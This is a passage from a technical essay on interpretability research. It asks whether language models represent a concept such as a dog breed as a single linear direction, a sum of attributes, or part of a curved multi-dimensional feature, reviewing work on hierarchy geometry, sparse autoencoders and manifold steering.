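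The published version of Park et al.'s paper has a control that partly answers the objection. With shuffled word vectors, the steps were still perpendicular to their parents, as expected from the six-word example. Park et al. then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's sample. The cosines for shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, while the cosines for real vectors stayed close to 0. Averaging overlapping sets of words therefore can't explain the whole result. The cosines for real vectors probably stayed near 0 because the real words of one kind resemble one another, so different samples give nearly the same vector.

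Another control replaced the true parent with a random concept. Its cosines were far from 0, but this is less informative than it looks, because subtracting an unrelated vector r from the child leaves −r in the difference, and −r has a negative dot product with r. The controls also don't support the claim about simplexes. Almost any three points form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions almost any thousand points form a simplex, whether or not the concepts are related.

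### The same geometry from counting words

Even if the geometry does reflect meaning, the model may not need anything specific to hierarchies to produce it. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive much of the geometry from how often words appear near each other. They assume that, after correcting for how common each word is, words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often. In real text, they found that average co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance. Each extra step in the hierarchy multiplies it by about 0.29 in their fitted curve.

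Co-occurrence counts determine the vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Nava and Wyart prove that, under this assumption, if every concept above the bottom level of the tree has two children, the strongest pattern in the word vectors depends only on a word's depth in the tree. They also prove that, of the patterns that separate branches, the strongest divides the two main branches, the next ones divide the branches within those, and the weakest distinguish the closest siblings.

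An example with two dog breeds, greyhound and poodle, and two cat breeds, Siamese and Persian, shows why the broad divisions come first. Suppose the corrected co-occurrence is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for two breeds of the same animal, and 0.1 for a dog breed with a cat breed. The contrast between dogs and cats gives +1 to each dog breed and −1 to each cat breed. Multiplying the greyhound's co-occurrences by these values and adding the results gives a strength of 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2. The contrast between greyhound and poodle has a strength of only 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Word2vec keeps the strongest patterns that fit into its dimensions, so with too few dimensions it would lose the distinction between breeds before the one between dogs and cats.

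In this example, which uses only co-occurrence counts, the step from dog to a breed is also perpendicular to the dog vector. If the dog vector is the average of the greyhound and poodle vectors, the step to greyhound is half the difference between greyhound and poodle. The dot product of the dog vector and this step is (1 − 1)/4 = 0, because the two breeds' vectors are equally long.

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on trees of 15 words taken from WordNet. The main patterns in the word vectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did for shuffled words, in both word2vec and Gemma 2B's output vectors. The match in Gemma held with or without the rescaling that Park et al.'s right angles depend on. Nava and Wyart also applied Park et al.'s measurement to vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent,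 but not when the parents were shuffled.

Finding perpendicular steps in Gemma is little evidence that it has a dedicated mechanism for handling kinds and sub-kinds. A model with such a mechanism might well have perpendicular steps, but so does a table of word counts. The finding isn't evidence against such a mechanism either. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for a model's function but isn't driven by it, which goes somewhat further than their results for language models support. They say their theory applies directly only to word2vec-style vectors, and that extending it to transformer training is an open problem. They also left out words with several meanings, which a language model has to interpret from context.

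### Parents in the middle layers

Output vectors don't show what a model does with "greyhound" while it reads a text. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked at middle layers across five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They included names of more than one token, which matters for breeds because the tokenizer might split a breed's name. They kept only the cases where the model picked the right parent in a multiple-choice question, so their scores describe how a model represents facts it has already learned.

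Sakata and colleagues start from the activation at the last token of the child's name, for example "Osaka". When the model computes that Osaka is in Japan, later layers turn this activation into one that represents the parent, "Japan". They approximated this computation with a linear map, which they estimated by measuring how small changes in the child's activation affect the parent's. They learned a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy, from only eight examples each. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction in the child's activation that represents "part of Japan".

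They used these directions in two tests. For accuracy, they took the dot product of a child's activation with every parent's direction and checked whether the right parent scored highest. For causality, they subtracted the true parent's direction from the child's activation at every layer, added another parent's, and checked whether the model now gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The test cases came from branches of the hierarchy that they hadn't used to learn the maps. The scores for organisms, on cases that all four models had answered correctly, were:

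| Model | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The parent was readable in all four models, but in the largest, Qwen3 14B, the edits rarely worked. Sakata and colleagues suggest that what influences this model's predictions may not be linearly encoded. Or it may be linearly encoded, but along directions their method doesn't find. Whether a direction seems to have any effect can depend on how a researcher estimates it. On their full set of organisms, their method reached an accuracy of 0.72 and a causality of 0.57 in Llama 3.1 8B, while a simple average of the children's activations reached 0.44 and 0.18.

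The scores peaked when the backwards map used about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. All the parents at one level of one domain share this smaller space, and each parent has one direction in it.

Maps learned in one domain often gave reasonable accuracy in another, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. This suggests that the directions that affect the output differ between domains such as cities and animals. Sakata and colleagues argue that the hierarchies still have a similar shape in each domain. They measured how the concept directions cluster and form loops, and found an average difference of 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of that gap may come from the procedure, because they computed the concept directions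 by averaging and running the map backwards but took the nouns straight from the model's activations.

This method also gives directions only for parents. If we applied it to "greyhound", we would look for the direction that means "is a dog", not one for the breed. A direction for the breed would require children of "greyhound", such as individual dogs. Mick the Miller, a famous racing greyhound of around 1930, could be a child of "greyhound", as Babe Ruth is a child of "baseball player" in the data on people. If the model had information about enough such dogs, the same two tests could show whether "is a greyhound" can be read from their names and whether editing it changes the model's answer.

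### More than one parent, and a change of context

In a tree, every concept has a single parent, but a greyhound is both a hound and a racing animal. WordNet also has concepts with more than one parent, and Park et al. used one parent for each when they computed the steps. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a structure that allows several parents. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region of the space where all its attributes are above their thresholds. If "dog" requires barking and having fur, and "greyhound" also requires being fast, the greyhound region lies inside the dog region and can also lie inside the region for fast animals.

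On this view, a model can place the greyhound correctly under "dog" without a vector for the breed, so a good fit to a hierarchy doesn't show that each concept in it has its own direction. Xiong reports supporting evidence from WordNet, including a set of animal concepts. GPT-4o generated the attributes and labeled which animals have them, so the evidence partly measures agreement between two language models.

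The last step, from "dog" to a breed such as "greyhound", may also depend on context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared activations for about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts that drew attention to, for example, the word's category or a typical situation. The size and direction of the shift differed from word to word. A word's shift was typically about 40 to 50 degrees away from the average shift, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees away. The shifts thus have a common part, but one vector can't describe them all. If "dog" and "greyhound" shift differently in text about racing, the step between them changes too, and an estimate from neutral sentences may be wrong there.

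Hu and colleagues found that the relations among the shifts were similar across the 23 models they studied. Knowing which words shift alike in one model helped predict the shifts of new words in another. Hu and colleagues also report that the similarity between models in how concepts relate can't be reduced to co-occurrence statistics. This doesn't contradict Nava and Wyart, who explain the geometry of a hierarchy, not the agreement between models in context. The findings suggest that relations such as "the greyhound is closer to the whippet than to the pug" are more likely than any particular direction to carry over from open models to GPT-3. Models that did better on a broad knowledge test agreed more closely with the most capable of the 23, so the agreement may be weaker for a model as early as GPT-3.

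### How far down the data reach

None of these studies reports a result for a dog breed. Park et al.'s diagrams place "dog" under "mammal", but the part of WordNet below "animal" that they measured has no separate entry for "dog". It ends at groups such as carnivores, perching birds and odd-toed ungulates because they required each concept to have at least 50 words. They counted plurals and capitalised forms, but "greyhound" still has only about four. The theory also predicts little about a concept with so few words, because its main claim is that many different words for the same kind have the same dot product with one vector.

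The organism hierarchy in Sakata and colleagues' data has three levels below the root, for example Mammal, Carnivora and panther. A breed would be one level below the species. The most specific contrast Nava and Wyart name is between a daisy and a poppy.

Extending the results to breeds is risky because the theory predicts that patterns at the bottom of the tree will be hard to separate. In the four-word example, the contrast between greyhound and poodle is as strong as the contrast between Siamese and Persian. When two patterns are equally strong, any mixture of them fits the data equally well, and Nava and Wyart note that random variation in real text mixes patterns of similar strength. With hundreds of breeds, there would be hundreds of such near-ties. A search for the strongest patterns could therefore find "dog" easily but return blends of several breeds instead of a separate pattern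 for greyhound.

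## A direction of its own or a sum of attributes

A model that keeps track of size, speed and hair length for many purposes could store the greyhound as a particular setting of those attributes, with nothing extra for the breed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes different cats as all scoring high on directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so that their activations lie in one region. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers who questioned Park et al.'s right angles, used a similar picture to argue that even if later layers read the breed and every attribute as directions, the activation wouldn't be the sum of them all.

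### Two lists for one activation

Bushnaq imagines a model with a thousand features for animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot". Each feature is a single number that is usually zero and can be read with a dot product. The thousand feature directions lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace spanned by directions for fifty attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is therefore a weighted sum of attribute directions.

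Some circuits (parts of the network that each do one job) read a single animal from this subspace, for instance to look up a fact about elephants. Others read a single attribute, such as furriness, to predict that an animal in the room will bother people with allergies. The size direction might also represent the size of houses and economies. Because circuits use both animals and attributes, both are features.

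Treating a breed and its attributes as separate features can count the breed twice, as an example with two attributes shows. Let size be the direction (1, 0), speed (0, 1) and greyhound (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. A text about a greyhound produces the activation (0.6, 0.8). This equals 1 × greyhound, and it also equals 0.6 × size + 0.8 × speed. But a sum over all the model's features has to include all three terms, which add up to (1.2, 1.6), twice the real activation.

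Halving every coefficient corrects the total, since 0.5 × greyhound + 0.3 × size + 0.4 × speed = (0.6, 0.8). But the coefficients then no longer equal the numbers that the model computes with. A layer that reads the greyhound direction still gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, although the greyhound coefficient is now 0.5, because the size and speed terms add the other 0.5. Similarly, a layer that reads size gets 0.6, and half of that comes from the greyhound term.

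This affects any diagram of the computation that has one node per coefficient. With the halved coefficients, a circuit that reads one animal would connect to fifty attributes, and a circuit that reads one attribute would connect to a thousand animals. If the diagram used only the animals, the animal circuits would look simple but the attribute circuits would still look complicated. If it used only the attributes, the reverse would be true.

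The additive claim is therefore false for this model. We can't make it true by choosing other variables, as we could in the coat-colour example, because the variables have to be the ones that the circuits read. Bushnaq suspects that real models are often like this, since there is little reason for separate circuits to share one list of directions, but he gave no measurement from a real model. He would look for features in the weights instead.

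### Whether a setting of attributes is a breed

In the discussion that followed, the commenter chanind objected that Bushnaq's model has no animal features, only attributes that often occur together. Suppose the pug is (−0.6, −0.8). A greyhound as small and slow as a pug would have the same activation, and no later layer could tell the two dogs apart. According to chanind, a true greyhound direction has to be compatible with any set of attributes. This requires a label, a direction that marks the breed and is nearly perpendicular to the attributes. With a greyhound label as a third entry, the small, slow greyhound is (−0.6, −0.8, 1) and the pug is (−0.6, −0.8, 0).

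Bushnaq agreed that his model can't represent a greyhound without attributes, or one whose attributes have arbitrary values. But he didn't accept that the attributes are therefore the only real units. A circuit may store facts about the particular combination of attributes that makes a greyhound, and that circuit would be hard to recognise if we described the network only in terms of attributes. By the same logic, he said, we could call the individual entries of the activation the base units of any network, which wouldn't help us understand it.

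He also argued that the model can represent an unusual greyhound by adding another direction to the breed's, though the two may interfere. By the earlier calculation, two random directions in fifty dimensions typically overlap by 1/√50, or 0.14. Suppose the greyhound direction has an overlap of −0.14 with "long-haired". If we add one unit of each, a layer that reads the breed gets 1 − 0.14 = 0.86, and so does a layer that reads hair length. Circuits with facts about greyhounds would probably still respond. If the dog is also small, and "small" has the same overlap with the greyhound direction, the greyhound reading falls to 0.72. With seven such attributes, it is about zero. Bushnaq replied that random directions would have a similar limit, because only about √50 ≈ 7 attributes could be active at once without too much interference.

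The figure of 0.14 is probably too low for real breeds, because it assumes random directions. A whippet shares most of a greyhound's attributes, and the attributes themselves are correlated. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) extracted directions for 28 semantic scales from models' word vectors, moved words along one scale and measured how the models' ratings changed on the others. The scales were strongly correlated, much as they are in human ratings. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that overlaps between such directions are large enough to affect behaviour. If the fifty correlated attributes had only ten independent dimensions, the typical overlap would be 1/√10, or 0.32, and three conflicting attributes would nearly cancel the greyhound reading.

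Another commenter proposed a thought experiment about fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Suppose we fine-tune the model on which animal names score well in Scrabble, and it learns a new attribute direction for this. Circuits formed during fine-tuning would check for "thin, fast, … and high-scoring", while the older ones would still check for "thin, fast, …". The two sets of circuits would then use different definitions of a greyhound. If the model had a label for greyhounds, both sets would use that label.

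Bushnaq answered that fine-tuning can move a label too, for instance to reduce its overlap with newly learned features. The old circuits would then read the old direction, and the new circuits would read a slightly different one. He thinks a good interpretability tool should show these as two related variables whether or not the model has a label. The old and new greyhound directions would also be close, with a cosine of √(50/51), or about 0.99, if the new attribute has the same weight as each of the fifty old ones. So I don't think the thought experiment can distinguish a model with a label from one without.

 

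Bushnaq's example proves that features can be one-dimensional and readable without adding up to the activation, though it gives no evidence that any real model works this way. If a circuit reads the combination of attributes for a greyhound, the greyhound counts as a feature of his model. The objection shows that this feature can't vary independently of the attributes, but most people wouldn't expect a breed to do so.

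Bushnaq added that his argument doesn't depend on leaving out labels. We can give the animals fifty extra dimensions with random directions, so that each animal has an attribute part and a label part. But this weakens the result, because all the attributes and labels now add up to the activation without counting anything twice. The activations are identical whether the circuits read only the label or the whole greyhound direction, attributes included. In the first case the additive claim is true, but in the second each circuit will still look as if it reads fifty-one things.

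### Red triangles

chanind saw the thousand animals as a case of a known problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Suppose a model stores colour and shape separately, with red at (1, 0) and triangle at (0, 1), so that a red triangle is (1, 1). An SAE can reconstruct this with a "red" latent and a "triangle" latent, each at value 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It can also use a single "red triangle" latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) and value 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the combined latent, even though the model has no variable for red triangles.

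The reduction in the sparsity penalty is much larger for a breed with fifty attributes. If each has a strength of 0.141, the penalty is 50 × 0.141λ ≈ 7.1λ for separate latents and 1λ for one greyhound latent. An SAE with enough latents would therefore be likely to learn a greyhound latent from a model that stores only attributes. It could learn one just as easily from a model with a breed label, so we can't tell from a clean greyhound latent which model we have.

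Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, pointed out that the sparsity penalty can also hide a rare feature. Suppose there are three features, and two of them are common and often active together. An SAE with three latents might use one for each common feature alone and one for the pair, leaving none for the third feature. The reconstruction is then wrong whenever the third feature occurs, but if it occurs rarely enough, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. A larger dictionary may not solve this, because the extra latents may go to different proportions of the two common features. A model could therefore have a feature for a rarely mentioned breed even though the SAE has no latent for it.

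*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on a network whose inputs each had one of two colours and one of two shapes. The network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. When colour and shape always had equal strength, four of five SAEs found none of the original features, and the fifth found one. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the colour-shape pairs even more cleanly in almost all training settings.

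Commenters objected that nothing in these activations singles out the original axes, so learning the diagonals could count as a success. The penalty favours the diagonals. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it averages 1λ for separate latents and 0.94λ for paired ones. But the network's features are the individual colours and shapes, because its output layer reads each one separately. An SAE trained only on the activations has no information about how the output layer reads them.

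Anders and colleagues then changed the data so that 75% of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. The SAEs found the original features more often, but not reliably. The penalty can't explain the remaining failures, because with the same spread of strengths it is now lower for separate latents, by 0.63λ to 0.77λ. Till suggested in a comment that training in so few dimensions gets stuck before it reaches the best solution. If so, the failures may be less common in larger SAEs.

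Till had proposed a penalty on the cosines between decoder directions, to discourage latents that share a component. It didn't help in the toy network, where the four paired directions are the original four rotated by 45 degrees and so are just as far apart. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) developed a similar penalty for language models in *OrtSAE*. *C²R* (2026) measures overlap by each latent's highest cosine with any other latent, and reports less overlap than competing methods in models of up to 8 billion weights. But low overlap may be the wrong goal for breeds, because if a model stores the greyhound and the whippet along similar directions, a penalty on similar directions will distort both.

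Levinson's *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead penalises latents whose directions a small second SAE can easily rebuild from shared parts. In GPT-2 large, the penalty split a latent for the word "too" into one for "excessively" and one for "also". An automated interpretability score rose modestly, from 0.230 to 0.248, while the reconstruction error grew by 9.3%. A stronger penalty made the reconstruction much worse without further benefit, which Levinson attributes to forcing apart directions that share genuine structure.

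*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* gives a more optimistic view. In two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, SAEs of increasing size found a growing set of stable latents, which the paper presents as the likely basic features. But a combination such as red triangle could also reappear in every larger SAE if it reduces the penalty enough, so stability alone doesn't show that a latent is a basic feature.

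### A greyhound without its attributes

To distinguish the two accounts, we can test whether any signal for the breed remains when the typical attributes are gone. For example, we could compare a model's activations for a small, long-haired, slow greyhound with those for a dog of another breed that has the same attributes. The activations should match if the model represents the greyhound only as a sum of attributes. If the model has a separate direction for the breed, they should differ along it by about as much as they would for an ordinary greyhound.

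We could also subtract the attributes from the activation. This leaves a greyhound reading of 0 in Bushnaq's original model, and 0.5 in the version with fifty extra dimensions if the attribute part and the label part are equally long. But we would need a complete list of attributes, because an overlooked one, such as "raced at tracks", would look like a label. Reversing the attributes in the text is also unreliable, because the word "greyhound" may still activate "fast" even when the sentence describes a slow dog. The word also leaves traces of its spelling in the activation, which could be mistaken for a breed label at the name's tokens.

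A clear remainder would answer chanind's question by showing that the breed isn't just its attributes. But later layers might still use the label and the attributes together, and then the additive claim would fail as before.

The published experiments closest to this test each cover part of it. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) includes answers from language models about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. One answer said it was still a raccoon because its genetic makeup hadn't changed, and another said it was both. But when the story was about a coffeepot rebuilt to hold birdseed, the answer was that it had become a bird feeder. So a model's answers can separate an animal's kind from its appearance. However, the story calls the animal a raccoon, so a model could get the kind from that earlier token without storing it separately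 from the attributes at the token where it answers.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) used activations from prompts that describe a thing and ask for its name, which avoids the problem of spelling. Classifiers could read many yes-or-no attributes from these activations, with an average F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) of about 80%. They did better on attributes such as an object's category than on visual ones. This suggests researchers could estimate many of the attributes they would need to subtract, though perhaps not a greyhound's build or coat.

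*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) looked for identity itself, using cases where one name refers to several entities or one entity has several names. A linear probe could tell entities apart in form almost perfectly, even in early layers. The activations still contained the entities' attributes, however, so the probe may have used those. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) compared the point where an activation is sufficient to produce an attribute, such as "German", with the point where the model can identify the entity. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, activations were sufficient to produce the attribute by the early-to-middle layers. The order of these steps could show whether a model needs the identity to find the attribute, but not whether the identity contains anything more than attributes.

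Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) came closest to a subtraction in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They took the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small and trained a second SAE to rebuild each one from a dictionary of 2,304 directions, using about four at a time. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientists", "famous people", "German" and "words starting with a capital E". The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part of Einstein's direction could include a label specific to him, but it could also include attributes that didn't fit into four terms. Levinson grants that Einstein may deserve a latent of his own even if his direction can be broken down into attributes, and the same could be true of the greyhound.

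## Concepts that take up more than one dimension

A breed could also be one value of a larger variable, rather than a direction of its own or a sum of attributes. In the earlier hypothetical example of slender breeds arranged in an arc, the variable was a position in a plane. Real models also contain variables like this, and the best-studied ones represent days of the week and months of the year.

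### Numbers that belong together

We can always write two unrelated features as a pair of numbers, so a definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude such pairs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a feature reducible if some shift and rotation of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

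Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of a place as an example of parts that might be independent, and the breed of a dog as an example of parts that never occur together. Suppose a model represents a greyhound as (1, 0, 0), a pug as (0, 1, 0) and a poodle as (0, 0, 1). The first number is nonzero only when the other two are zero, so we can split it off as a one-dimensional greyhound feature. This is only an illustration, since Engels and colleagues didn't measure how any model represents breeds.

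Seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon can't be split like this. Each axis passes through at most two corners, so at least three days have two nonzero coordinates however we rotate the axes. The coordinates aren't independent either, because knowing one narrows the other down to one or two values.

Real activations are too noisy to meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. They acknowledge that the definition is purely statistical and ignores what later layers do. For example, tall dogs tend to be heavy, so height and weight could count as one irreducible feature even in a model whose later layers always use them separately.

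### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for irreducible features. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, an SAE with only two latents for that plane would usually need both at once. The sparsity penalty is lower if the SAE instead learns many latents that point to different parts of the circle. Neighbouring latents then have similar decoder directions, so the researchers grouped latents by the cosine similarity of those directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked for irreducible shapes in the result.

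In GPT-2 small, the groups for days, months and years of the 20th century ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 groups. The days and months each lay in calendar order around a circle, and Mistral 7B had similar circles.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right even though it has the circles, so a model can have a circular representation without being able to do this arithmetic.

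Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the circle in the activation at the day or month token, using the two models that could do the task. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, the angle around the circle encoded the day.

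Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the circles play a smaller role in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 rather than rotating August halfway round a circle. It uses the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

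The circle was present at the month's token throughout. At the last token, it appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs at layer 18. So a model may represent a concept with a curved arrangement but do its calculations elsewhere.

### Curves, surfaces and distances

When a concept varies continuously, its values can trace a curve or surface, called a representation manifold, in activation space. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. They assume that each value has its own direction and that the correspondence between values and directions is continuous both ways. An interval of values then gives a curve, a circle gives a loop, and m separate values give m separate points.

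Their main theorem also assumes that, for nearby values, cosine similarity falls as the distance between the values grows. If so, distance along the manifold is proportional to distance between the values. In GPT-2 small, the years of the 20th century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. The distances matched a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. Modell and colleagues had to propose such scales by hand, which they note would be hard for a concept like emotion.

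Storing a quantity on a curve can also let a weighted sum pick out values that it couldn't pick out on a straight line. Suppose a model stores a dog's size s on a line from −1 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. Any weighted sum either rises or falls along the whole line, so it can't pick out medium-sized dogs. If the model stores (s, s²) instead, the next layer can compute 1 − s², which is 1 for a medium-sized dog and 0 at both extremes.

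### Counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input doesn't include the length of each token.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that the model stores the count along one line.

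The same data can also be described with separate latents. A variant of the SAE had ten latents for the character count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths gave a position between them. Together, the ten latents closely reproduced the curve.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions from an early layer, which had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also took a line of 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. Replacing it only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

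They give two reasons why one dimension wouldn't be enough. First, if 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray, either the largest count would need an enormous vector or neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line's width. An attention head does this by rotating one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which produces a large dot product when the line is nearly full. If the count and width were each represented by one number, the dot product would multiply them and would have no peak near the end of the line.

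A latent for "35 to 55 characters" covers one part of a curve, though it looks like a separate concept when viewed alone. Similarly, a clean greyhound latent could cover one part of a surface that represents many breeds.

### Steering along a curve

If a concept's values lie on a curve, moving an activation in a straight line may take it through points that no text produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about days, months, letters and ages (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved activations along it.

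Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the model's answers through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while steering along a straight path made probability jump between non-adjacent days. Across the four tasks, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight path, by Wurgaft and colleagues' measure. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for steering along a curve when a model estimates the mean of a set of numbers.

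These results don't show that the model uses the points between days to represent times in between. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation towards the previous and next day, which suggested that the ring represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation around the ring at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, like a series of steps. The stable areas also extended inwards and outwards from the ring, forming seven spokes.

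Clock times did shift the days slightly round the ring, by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. But phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them by similar amounts, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving it along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. I find this convincing for weekdays, and it means that a smooth curve through the averages for several dog breeds wouldn't show that the model represents anything between those breeds.

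### Three pictures of breed space

A dog's breed is a category, while its size, coat length and ancestry vary by degree. The activations could reflect this difference in at least three ways.

If breeds are separate points, greyhound texts would form a tight cluster once we remove everything unrelated to breed, with empty space between it and the whippet cluster. A single direction would then represent a breed well, particularly if each breed has its own dimension, but less well if many breeds share a few dimensions. If seven breeds are evenly spaced on a ring, each breed's direction has a cosine of 0.62 with each neighbour's. If whippet and greyhound are neighbours, a whippet represented at strength 1.7 would give a greyhound reading of 1.05, slightly more than a greyhound at strength 1.

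**Points on a surface.** Here a cross between a greyhound and a whippet would fall between the two breeds, and moving the activation from one to the other would change the model's answers gradually. Suppose the surface is flat, with coordinates for size and coat length:

- greyhound: (1, −1)
- pug: (−1, −1)
- Afghan hound: (1, 1)
- Pekingese: (−1, 1)
- border collie: (0, 0)

The weighted sum "size minus coat length" is 2 for the greyhound and at most 0 for the others. But it really measures how large and short-haired a dog is, so a Great Dane at (1.5, −1) would score 2.5. No direction at all picks out the border collie, because its reading is always the average of the other four. If the surface bulges upwards in the middle, the added height can pick out the collie. A single direction therefore approximates a breed on a surface only if the breed is at an edge or the surface curves enough around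 it. (Park et al.'s simplex result counts against a flat surface at the model's last step.)

A breed could be **a region with variation inside it**. Greyhound texts would then form a wider cluster, with a puppy in one part and a retired racer in another. If the cluster is small compared with its distance from other breeds, one direction is still enough to identify a greyhound, but it leaves out the position inside the cluster. If age moves every breed's activation in the same way, age is a separate feature and leaving it out loses nothing about the breed. But if some of the variation exists only for greyhounds, such as a racing grade that later layers use together with the breed, one number doesn't fully describe the concept. The weekdays look like a mixture of the first and third pictures, because the days are separate and the time of day varies mostly outside the ring.

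### How far the exceptions reach

Circular features are evidence against the strong linear hypothesis only in its one-dimensional form, and even a curved feature can be read linearly in pieces. Each of the ten character-count latents covers a range of the curve, and a researcher might need only the range for "greyhound". Reading many such pieces turns one simple operation on a curve into many interactions between latents, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs can represent a manifold either in pieces like this or with a compact group of latents that spans it.

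Another argument for treating a breed as a single direction is that the exceptions found so far mostly have a cyclic or ordered structure, which breeds lack. The 2026 literature largely supports the claim about the exceptions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports circles for cyclic time, open curves for historical time and curved sheets for maps, and cites other work on colour, temperature and age. The word features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* instead form clusters within clusters, with medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology as separate groups inside the sciences. Breeds within types of dog seem closer to this nested structure.

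But researchers have mostly studied concepts that they expected to have an order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) points out that earlier methods for steering along manifolds needed labelled averages and a cyclic or sequential structure chosen in advance, and proposes a method that needs neither. Engels and colleagues found few irreducible features, but couldn't tell whether few exist or their search missed others, including any with more than two dimensions.

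The part about breeds is weaker. Breeds have no calendar order, but they can be more or less similar in size, coat and ancestry, and those similarities could place them on a surface, like places on a map. Places on a map have no single order either, only distances from each other. Wurgaft and colleagues also steered successfully on a grid of arbitrary words whose layout the model had learned from the prompt. Colour may be a better comparison than weekdays, since "red" and "orange" are separate names for parts of a continuous range.

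## How an SAE's latents depend on its training

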